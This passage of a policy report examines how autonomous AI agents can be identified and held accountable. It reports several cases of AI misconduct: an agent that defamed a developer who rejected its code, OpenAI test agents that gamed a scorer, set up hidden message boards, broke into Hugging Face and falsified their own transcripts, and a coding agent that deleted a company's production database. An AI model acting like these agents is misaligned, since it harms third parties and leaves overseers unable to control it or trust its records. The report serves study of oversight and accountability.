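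The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material and presented invented details as facts. The public record that lets other programmers judge his code also gave the agent material for its attack.

#### What outsiders could see

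Anyone could read the agent's code submissions, comments and blog. Its profile displayed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recognised as a likely sign of OpenClaw. GitHub also shows when an account acts, and Shambaugh used these times in a follow-up post to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period.

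Nobody could keep up such a schedule by hand, so Shambaugh took it as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The times could not show whether its operator had told it beforehand to retaliate against anyone who got in its way. Outsiders also could not see who the operator was, which models the agent used or where it ran.

#### What Shambaugh and GitHub could do

Shambaugh had already kept the agent's code out of matplotlib, but he could not take down the post or stop the agent from approaching other projects, which it continued to do. No AI company ran the agent, so he had no central operator to complain to. He published his own account and asked whoever was responsible to get in touch.

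GitHub had more power. Its terms of service make the owner of an automated account responsible for what the account does and let GitHub suspend accounts. A suspension would have stopped the agent from working on GitHub under that name, but the program would have kept running and its operator could have tried to open another account.

Removing the account could also have removed evidence. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent but asked GitHub to leave the account online as a public record, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The account has since become inactive.

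#### Whether anyone found the operator

Nobody publicly identified the operator, who came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

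The operator also published the agent's instructions, which included orders to have strong opinions and not to back down, and permission to rewrite the instructions themselves. They contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. This was probably the most useful evidence in the case, and outsiders had it only because the operator, who is anonymous, chose to share it. Shambaugh believes the operator's account, but nobody can question the operator without knowing who they are.

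Warnings about the agent spread. The AI Incident Database has an entry that names it and lists its deployer as unknown. A maintainer who read about the case could recognise the account and refuse its code. Despite the publicity, people disagreed about what had happened. About a quarter of those who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder.

There is little sign that visibility deterred the operator, who left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared, while the story was attracting wide attention. Operators can ignore public anger more easily when nobody knows who they are.

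### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In the July case, the operator was OpenAI, a large company that could switch the agents off. It was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal software service. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

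METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Many had received tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

The table shows what people knew at each stage. It draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and reports by METR and Axios.

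| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left messages for each other and reached the internet during training | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' message board | On-call staff, who decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident | Incident leaders, who did not know about the message board |
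| 8 July | The agents set up a new message board after OpenAI restarted the tests | The agents; OpenAI did not connect the activity to an attack until 20 July |
| 11–13 July | The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers until Hugging Face cut them off | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not the operator's name |
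| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

#### Why OpenAI did not stop them

Two groups inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the outage. The people handling the outage removed exposed credentials, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the software service. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI thought it had solved the problem and resumed work, but two days later the agents recreated the board by a different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

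OpenAI also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says that, in its own test after the event, the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert still might not have prevented the break-in, because staff had looked into the alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

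OpenAI now expects staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff no longer have to understand an incident before they stop it.

#### What Hugging Face did without knowing the operator

Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own servers a week before anyone told it whose they were. According to OpenAI (2026), it had already done so when the two companies' security teams made contact. Hugging Face also closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and said the company had informed law enforcement.

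The operator's identity affected the response to the incident. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, which Hugging Face could not have done. OpenAI also searched its records for other victims, found that the agents had used accounts at four further services during the incident, and began notifying the owners of those services. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. The states could take these steps because there was a company to contact and it had records to hand over.

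#### How far investigators could rely on the records

OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of these transcripts. METR saw only small tests of the falsification method, but could not rule out more extensive changes that it had missed.

The agents had wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, but this did not make them stop. Many looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate, and at least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering their records. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators. Even so, a log that an agent can edit is weak evidence about that agent, a weakness Saltzer and Schroeder identified in 1975.

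Investigators also need computing power and suitable AI models to analyse the records they collect. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days at OpenAI because the transcripts were so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents were often unreliable. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

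METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The account of which employees knew what, and when, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Four older disclosure systems

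Two incidents are too few to show whether disclosure generally changes behaviour. Governments and companies have tried disclosure in other fields for decades, and the results of some of those systems have been measured.

#### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but it does not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures by site.

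Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did.

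Disclosure cannot be credited with the whole decline. Congress also tightened the law on air pollution in 1990, and the factories estimate their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with air monitor readings. For some chemicals, the large reductions companies reported did not appear in the readings.

#### Trial reporting on ClinicalTrials.gov

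In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that had not been registered in a public database. Existing trials had until September 2005 to register, and researchers who ignored the rule risked being unable to publish years of work. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website that lists medical studies, rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714 (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005).

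A US law of 2007 went further and required the sponsors of many trials to post their results, usually within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and for 64% by the time of the study. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration had not imposed any by then. Goldacre's group at Oxford set up a website that names the sponsors of overdue trials, but the group cannot penalise them.

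Both cases involved the same website and many of the same researchers. Journal editors could refuse a paper from an unregistered trial, while a sponsor that withheld results usually faced no consequences.

#### Remote ID for drones

Remote ID works much like a number plate for drones. Under a US rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to enforce in March 2024, most drones must broadcast an identification number, their position, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. People nearby can pick up the signal with a phone, but need the FAA's registration data to connect the number to an owner.

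GAO, the congressional auditor, reviewed the system in June 2024 and found that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had few resources to help them use it. The FAA was working on a way for police to look up drone owners directly but had no release date. GAO examined whether police could use the signals but did not measure how many drones complied by sending them.

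A drone can fly without broadcasting an identification number, so police may have no number to trace in the cases where they most need the pilot's name.

#### Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate confirming that it owns its name, issued by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Anyone can search the logs, and if someone deletes an entry, others can detect it.

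In September 2015, Google found in the logs that an authority owned by Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more within minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for unregistered domain names. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates for Chrome to keep trusting them. After further problems emerged in 2017, Symantec sold the business, and Chrome stopped accepting its old certificates the following year.

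Since 2018, Chrome has shown a warning instead of the website when a new public certificate is missing from the Certificate Transparency logs. Stark and colleagues (2019), in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, found that Certificate Transparency was widely adopted and caused little disruption. However, the logs reveal the names of new websites, so attackers can use them to find sites that their owners have not yet secured.

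### Why some disclosure changed behaviour

| System | What happens to someone who does not disclose | Who acted on the information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | The agency can fine the factory | Investors and company managers | Reported releases fell by about 45% in 11 years, partly for other reasons |
| Trial registration | Leading journals refuse the paper | Journal editors | Registrations rose by 73% in five months |
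| Trial results | Fines were possible, but there had been none by 2020 | Mostly researchers who publicised delays | 41% reported on time |
| Remote ID | The FAA can penalise the pilot if it finds them | Few local police forces by 2024 | Police made little use of it |
| Certificate Transparency | Chrome blocks the website with a warning | Browser makers and website owners | Wide adoption; Chrome dropped Symantec |

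Change came fastest where someone refused to deal with those who did not disclose. Journals and browsers had this power because researchers want to publish and websites want visitors. Since journals and browsers acted as enforcement points, trial registration and Certificate Transparency show how much more visibility achieves with control, and are poor evidence of what it achieves without it.

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best evidence that publicity can work without such a refusal, but the plants it covered were unusually exposed to publicity. A chemical plant cannot change its name and move overnight, its owner may have shareholders, and its neighbours can compare this year's figure with last year's. Being identifiable makes pressure possible, but someone still has to apply it. The sponsors of late trials were as easy to identify as the chemical plants, but few of their shareholders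 or customers seem to have cared about a missing entry on a website.

OpenAI is closer to the chemical plant. It has a name, customers and offices where it can be served with a subpoena. It has changed its procedures since the break-in, though it also had its own reasons to want agents out of its systems. The person behind MJ Rathbun is closer to the pilot of a silent drone, because thousands of people could watch the agent work but none of them could hold its operator responsible.

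## Proposals to make agents register or identify themselves

MJ Rathbun's operator could stay anonymous because the people who dealt with the agent couldn't look up who ran it. Lawyers, researchers and several governments now want agents to be linked to a known person or company before the agents do business with strangers. Each company registry described earlier serves one organisation's administrators, but most of these schemes would cover a whole economy. Whether such a scheme could stop an agent depends on who must comply, who checks, whether anyone can make that check today, and what happens to an agent that doesn't comply.

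### Hadfield's case for registration

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts with the difficulty of suing over what an agent does. Suppose a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Over several months, the agent might sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices with little human involvement. If it fails to pay a supplier, the supplier may be unable to find out who launched the agent, and so may have nobody to sue.

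A company that does business in a US state must file the name and address of someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf, so a supplier suing the company can look this up instead of tracking down the shareholders. Hadfield wants a similar public record for agents. If lawmakers make users or developers liable for what their agents do, the record would identify the liable person. If they one day let agents own property and be sued, it would show which assets belong to which agent.

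To enforce this, Hadfield would require anyone who does business with an agent to confirm that its registration is valid. Similarly, employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may work in the country, and banks face penalties if they don't check that a business customer has registered. If the government revoked an agent's registration, law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with it. The program could keep running, but it would lose most of its economic value.

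Businesses would have to check the register often, because one that checked only when it first dealt with an agent would miss a later revocation. Hadfield raises this issue for a parallel scheme to register advanced AI models, where a buyer might have to check every time it calls the model. She leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check that the model is registered, partly because she considered such models too small to count as advanced. That reason is now out of date, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

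In February, Hadfield found no US registration system specifically for AI, though China already registered algorithms and chatbots. She accepts that private registries could help their own members but thinks only a public one could settle claims by outsiders, such as someone defrauded by an agent.

In August, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) described a voluntary registration scheme that came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An operator would register an agent with a third party and receive an identifier that works like a licence plate. Strangers could learn nothing from the identifier itself, but the registry could trace it to a person. A business could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for details such as which model the agent uses and how much it may spend.

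This version needs no new law, so it could start soon, but businesses could still choose to serve unregistered agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary banking could turn to cryptocurrency, which has no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that AI companies train their models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly approved it. Someone could remove that training by modifying an open-weight model.

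### Companies that agents run

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, proposes a compulsory scheme based on a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued.

Suppose a wholesaler sets up an A-corp to manage a warehouse. The wholesaler gives a digital key to an AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to buy up to $10,000 of stock until the end of the month. A national registry records the owner, the public keys and these limits. If one of the agents tries to order $12,000 of stock, the supplier's software checks the order against the registry and rejects it. The supplier sees that the credential is valid but does not normally learn who owns the A-corp, though investigators could find out.

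Arbel and colleagues also intend the A-corp to solve the counting problem. A court could take the A-corp's money whenever any agent using its key caused harm, so it would not need to know how many agents were involved. An AI manager that shared the key with agents pursuing other goals would risk losing the resources it needs to pursue its own. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to share control only with agents that have similar goals, and they expect careless A-corps to go bankrupt.

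Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent that secretly copied itself outside the A-corp would struggle to rent computing, because sellers would prefer a customer they can sue. This is a prediction about how future agents will behave, and it applies only to agents that depend on the A-corp's resources, since an agent that runs on its owner's graphics card doesn't need to rent computing.

#### Why the scheme is compulsory

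Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to demand registration without being required to, particularly before extending credit, but they don't expect enough businesses to do so. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to choose a registered one. Some agents will lie about being registered. Sellers of illegal goods don't want to know who their buyers are, and neither do ordinary businesses that would lose sales by asking.

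The law would require agents to present A-corp credentials when they take economically significant actions, and require businesses and platforms to verify those credentials. A business that failed to verify an agent could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents could lose access to banks and payment networks, and people who presented false credentials could face prosecution. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

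The registry does not exist, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, but browsers already use the techniques for checking a signature billions of times a day. Legislators have also begun to consider companies run by agents. Argentina's president has proposed a law to create them, according to Hadfield and colleagues. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Delaware's version would let an agent sign contracts, own property and be sued as part of a supervised pilot program. Creating such companies does not by itself require shops to turn away agents without one.

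People who buy things for themselves would face no new checks under the A-corp scheme, so a supplier would need to know that its customer was an agent before asking for a credential. An assistant that shops through its user's browser, as Perplexity's Comet does, could pass as the user by presenting no credential.

### Organisations that admit only registered agents

An organisation could also refuse unregistered agents without waiting for a law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as part of a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Nooriam, the company that develops and stewards AULA's protocols, would benefit if others adopted them.

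AULA links each agent to an identified person or company and to a machine-readable legal document that sets out what the agent may do. Before the agent acts, software called a legal interlock checks the action against the document, then allows the action, refuses it or passes it to a person to decide. When agents from two companies deal with each other, each company's software also checks the other agent's credential.

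Blycha and colleagues want governments to make registration a condition of doing business, as it is for companies, and compare this to registering vehicles and ships. Until then, they say, an organisation can adopt the rule on its own, just as it can decline a customer who won't show identification. The rule would also cover shadow agents, which employees introduce without registering them, because these agents would have no credential that the organisation's systems accept. An agent that uses the employee's own login would still get around the rule.

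Blycha and colleagues report that leading banks already block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer has authorised. A credential showing what the customer has authorised would give those banks a reason to let some agents back in.

#### Agents that copy themselves

*Law at the Speed of AI* also considers agents that nobody would register, such as copies that an agent makes of itself. It cites an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the break-in step trivial. Blycha and colleagues accept that AULA would not stop such an agent from taking over a computer, and they regard preventing that as a job for network security. They argue that participating organisations would refuse to deal with the copy when it tried to buy computing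 power or sell its work, and that its opportunities would shrink as more organisations joined.

AULA's proponents concede that its effect is largely confined to registered agents. A supercomputer simulation is comparing the harm that agents cause with and without AULA, but no results have been published yet, so the claimed reduction in harm is still a hypothesis.

### China's identity layer

China has built a national system that links agents to verified people without telling businesses who those people are. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it from the inside, since they built it with the government bodies that run it. For an individual, it works as follows:

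1. The person proves their identity, including with a face scan, to an online service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, another government body.
2. The person installs the Center's connecting software and registers a public key for the agent. The Center issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person.
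3. When the agent contacts a service that demands proof, it uses the credential to create a new proof for that request. The service checks the proof and keeps a record, but doesn't learn the person's name.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number, then order the ministry to match it to a name.

The ministry knows who the person is but not which agents they have, and the Center knows the agents but not the person's name, so a thief who stole one body's records could not connect an agent to a person. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both bodies could make that connection, and that no technical barrier prevents it from doing so improperly. They recommend independent oversight and published statistics on tracing, but the system has neither.

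The Center can also revoke an agent's credential. The revocation takes effect the next time a service checks the credential. Its staff may block a person's agents only when an authorised government agency formally asks them to. Which agencies qualify and how somebody could appeal are still undecided.

#### What operates and what is planned

The ministry's identity service for people operates under rules that took effect in July 2025. When He and colleagues wrote, the layer for agents was complete and in internal testing, and a public launch was planned for the third quarter of 2026. They give no figures for its use.

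No law requires agents to be registered in this system, but a service can refuse an agent that lacks the credential. The pressure to register will depend on how many services require the credential. He and colleagues say they don't know whether a future law will make registration compulsory.

The system has weaknesses that a legal mandate would not fix. Because a person proves their identity only once, somebody could pay a stranger to pass the face scan and then register any number of agents in that stranger's name. An investigator who traced one of those agents would find the stranger. Businesses also can't see when two agents belong to the same person, so someone whose agent has been banned can return with another. A victim of fraud can't learn who was responsible without going through the authorities.

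### Proposals in Estonia and the US Senate

Estonia's government has drafted a much smaller scheme. People could register an "agent code" that distinguishes an agent from the person it acts for, and authorities could look up that person in a shared register, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The first plan let individuals and companies each register several agents, but the government has narrowed it to one agent per individual while it assesses how the system works. Experts have warned that the scheme could create security risks and miss its goals. One code per person is also a poor fit for agents that start other agents to help with a task.

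In June, US senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would set standards and certify independent bodies to assess agent providers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026). Each agent would have to be linked to its human operator. Platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers would have to let users choose at least one approved provider.

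That last rule would give agent makers a reason to identify their agents, because identification could lead to approval and help an agent get in, rather than only making it easier to block. The text was still a discussion draft in June, and it would not stop anyone from running an unapproved agent.

### Official rules and guidance

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's registration duty covers only certain high-risk systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its maker intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. This test is hard to apply to an agent that can attempt almost any office task.

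In May, the European Commission published draft guidelines under which a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider (the company that offers it) consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. If the instructions showed an agent marking exams, it would still be high-risk even if a disclaimer elsewhere ruled out that use.

Before selling a system intended for one of the sensitive areas, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. According to Blycha and colleagues, this applies even if the provider has concluded that the system isn't high-risk. They point out that the database entry has no connection to what the system does once it is running, and that most agents probably fall outside the sensitive areas. A website can't use the database to decide whether to serve an agent's request.

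Under the EU AI Act, the deployer of an AI system is the person or organisation that uses it. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties could help investigators if a bank's agent wrongly refused loans. But the Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so someone who runs an agent at home as a hobby has none of these duties.

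A company that adapts a general-purpose agent for a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. An amendment that the EU adopted in June requires the original provider to give that company technical documents, details of known failures and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system should not be adapted for high-risk uses. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so the database and the deployer duties do not constrain agents much yet.

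The companies behind the most capable models have separate duties and can follow a voluntary code to show compliance. Companies that follow it must test how a model behaves when it uses tools and pursues goals over time, monitor the model after release, and restrict or withhold it if its risks are unacceptable. These measures can make agents built on the model safer, but they do not identify the people who run those agents.

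#### Singapore, the UK and US states

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what the agents can access, make people accountable for them, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary and may improve how careful companies run their agents, but it gives outsiders no way to refuse agents from companies that are less careful.

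The UK has so far offered a non-binding principle. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. To apply the principle to a self-hosted agent, a government would have to decide who must be able to stop it.

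California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York has opened a register for these developers before its law takes effect in January 2027, the trade publication The Paypers reported in November. The laws could apply to OpenAI after an incident like the July break-in, but they do not apply to an individual who runs an agent on someone else's model, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

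### How refusals could create a boundary

An operator can simply ignore a register of agents, so these schemes depend on other businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Company registration works largely this way. An unregistered company can physically trade, but banks, suppliers and courts ask for the registration, and without it a company finds it hard to open an account or borrow money. Each business that refuses unregistered agents similarly adds an enforcement point, and a register gives all these businesses the same thing to ask for.

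Refusing unregistered agents can also become more profitable as more operators register. Suppose the shop from the earlier example, which earns €5 on an honest order and loses €200 on a fraudulent one, gets 1,000 orders a month from agents, of which 10 are fraudulent. If no agents have registered, refusing them all would avoid €2,000 in fraud losses but give up €4,950 from the 990 honest orders, so the shop serves them.

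Suppose honest operators begin to register and fraudsters do not. Once about 60% of the honest orders come from registered agents, the 400 that still come from unregistered agents earn the shop €2,000, exactly what the fraud costs it. Above that level, the shop makes more money by refusing unregistered agents, even if no law requires it to. The remaining honest operators then have a stronger reason to register.

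A law could therefore require only a few important businesses, such as banks and payment companies, to check agents, and only until registration became normal. But the threshold depends on fraudsters staying unregistered. If half of them registered under borrowed names, refusing unregistered agents would not be profitable for a shop until about 80% of honest orders came from registered agents, and the shop would still receive orders from the registered fraudsters.

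Operators also need a reason to register early, when few businesses ask for registration. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes giving them limited liability, which draws many people to form companies. If an agent caused losses, its owner's other assets would usually be safe, but a court could remove the protection in cases of abuse. Limited liability would appeal most to people with assets to protect. According to Blycha and colleagues, Werbach's highest level of registration would also require a bond, money set aside to cover possible claims. Hadfield and colleagues warn that a separate legal status for agents could help people escape responsibility by shifting it to the agent.

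#### What the comparison with banks leaves out

Most of these schemes would ask only agents for identification, so a business would first have to recognise an agent. The shop in the calculation would then again risk turning away human customers. Banks don't have to make this distinction because they ask every customer for identification.

A government could remove this difficulty by making everyone identify themselves online, but that would greatly reduce privacy. Starting registration with businesses that already identify their customers, such as banks, would also avoid the difficulty, but registration would add less there because the business already knows whom to hold responsible. Registration would still let a bank see what an agent is allowed to do and cut off the agent without closing the customer's account.

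The scheme also needs an up-to-date register, penalties for businesses that profit from not asking, and agreements between countries. He and colleagues expect countries with strong courts to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, which would split the market for agents. An operator refused by European services could then look for services elsewhere.

#### Whom registration would still miss

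Even if most businesses refused unregistered agents, some agents would never face the check. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited security flaws, so a rule for admitting customers would not have stopped them. An agent that works only on its owner's files doesn't need any business to serve it. Others could use cryptocurrency, stolen accounts or the name of a stranger paid to pass an identity check.

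Registration also does little to prevent harm by properly registered agents. In the third email setting, the employee could register the agent running on their home computer under their real name. If the webmail service demanded a credential, the agent would supply it, and the customer file would still reach the wrong person, though the employer would have a better chance of finding out who sent it.

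The table applies the four questions to each scheme.

| Scheme | Who must comply | Who checks | What happens to an agent that doesn't comply | Does the check exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's public registration | Whoever the law makes responsible for registering an agent; everyone who deals with agents | Those who deal with agents | Law-abiding businesses refuse it | No |
| Hadfield and colleagues' third-party identifiers | Nobody | Any business that chooses to | Each business decides | Some standards exist, but no common registry |
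| Arbel and colleagues' A-corps | Agents taking economically significant actions; businesses and platforms | Businesses and platforms, using a national registry | Businesses refuse it or risk sharing liability | No |
| AULA | Agents that want to deal with a participating organisation | The organisation's own software | That organisation refuses it | In simulation; no public register |
| China's identity layer | Nobody, unless a service demands the credential | The service | That service refuses it; others may accept it | Built; public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
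| Estonia's agent code | Nobody; individuals may register one agent | Authorities | No refusal announced | No; draft |
| Warner's draft bill | Providers that want approval; large platforms | Independent bodies that the Federal Trade Commission certifies | It lacks the approved providers' route onto large platforms | No; discussion draft |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and professional deployers | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | Authorities can act against the company once they find a breach | No; duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest |
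| Singapore's framework | Nobody; voluntary | The organisation itself | Nothing | Only inside organisations that follow it |
| UK call for human control | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large AI developers | State authorities | Nothing happens to the agent; its developer may face a penalty | In California; in New York from January 2027 |

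## Controls that do not depend on knowing the agent

Registration does not control an agent that is never identified as one, such as a script that logs in with its owner's password. An organisation can instead guard the things an agent might act on, such as customer records or a bank account. For example, a payment system can require proof of delivery before it pays, whether the request comes from a person, a registered agent or an unknown script. Where no such guard exists, the law may still hold somebody liable for the harm.

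### Narrow access to data and systems

An agent that runs in its user's session inherits the user's permissions, so a company can limit unknown agents by limiting their users' permissions. Many employees hold standing permissions, which stay in force whether or not they need them that day. Suppose Nadia manages 200 customer accounts, but her login opens far more, partly because nobody removed the permissions from her previous job. If the company restricts her access to what she needs now, any agent running in her session is restricted too.

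| | Standing permissions | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | All 40,000 | Her 200 accounts; others for one day, after a colleague approves |
| Export of records to a file | Any number | None |
| Suppliers' bank details | Can change them | No access |

Suppose Nadia runs an agent that copies one record every two seconds, as in the earlier example, and the security team notices after ten hours. Under the old permissions, the agent will have copied 18,000 records. Under the new permissions, it can copy only 200, which takes less than seven minutes, so detecting it sooner would hardly reduce the loss. The new permissions limit the loss even if the company doesn't know that Nadia uses an agent.

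Credentials for programs can be too broad as well. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it, according to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent used an access token created for routine work on web domains, but the token could also delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's system carried out the request as it would any other authenticated command.

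Railway recovered the data. Its customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. A token limited to web domains would have prevented this deletion, while the delay lets customers undo a deletion no matter who requested it.

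Permissions also mattered in the December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, which the Financial Times blamed on Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon disputes this account, describing a brief interruption to one cost-tracking service in one region and blaming a wrongly configured role. A spokesperson said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (The Stack, *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*). Whichever account is right, a narrower role would probably have prevented the outage. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

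An agent with narrow access can still misuse the permissions it has. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent that opens 200 customer records one at a time, each with permission, and compiles them into a database that no employee may export. Nadia's agent could do the same with her 200 accounts. The company could limit her login to 30 records a day, so that copying them all would take seven days. It should count records per login, because she could get around a per-agent limit by starting a second agent.

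Tight permissions also slow people down. If Nadia has to wait a week to see a colleague's account, she may start keeping private copies of records, and the company can't control what an agent does with those copies.

### Evidence before an irreversible action

An employee may have access to a payment system without being entitled to make a particular payment. In an insurance example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a junior underwriter can technically trigger a payout but has no authority to approve it for that case. The paper's controller also accounts for whether an action can be undone. When there is uncertainty about a reversible action, the controller may let it proceed and monitor the result, but it can refer a similarly uncertain irreversible action to a person for a decision.

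*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes removing the agent's power to perform high-risk actions. The proposal follows the way institutions control powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a separate source, so nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning.

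The paper's own examples are prescribing drugs and releasing software, but the method would also suit payments. Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier's invoice for €18,000:

1. The agent sends the request to a central program called the hub. The hub creates a random identifier for this request and returns it with a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to each source of evidence. The purchasing system confirms that the company ordered the goods at that price, the warehouse system confirms that they arrived, and the supplier register confirms the supplier's bank account. Each source signs its statement, which includes the identifier and an expiry time.
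3. The agent gives the statements to the hub. The hub checks that every signature is genuine, that the identifiers match, that no statement has expired and that none is missing. It then applies a fixed rule, such as paying only if the price and bank account in the statements match the request. If any check fails, it refuses.
4. If the request passes, the hub makes the payment itself or gives the agent a credential that works only for this payment. It records the decision and the evidence in a log designed to reveal tampering.

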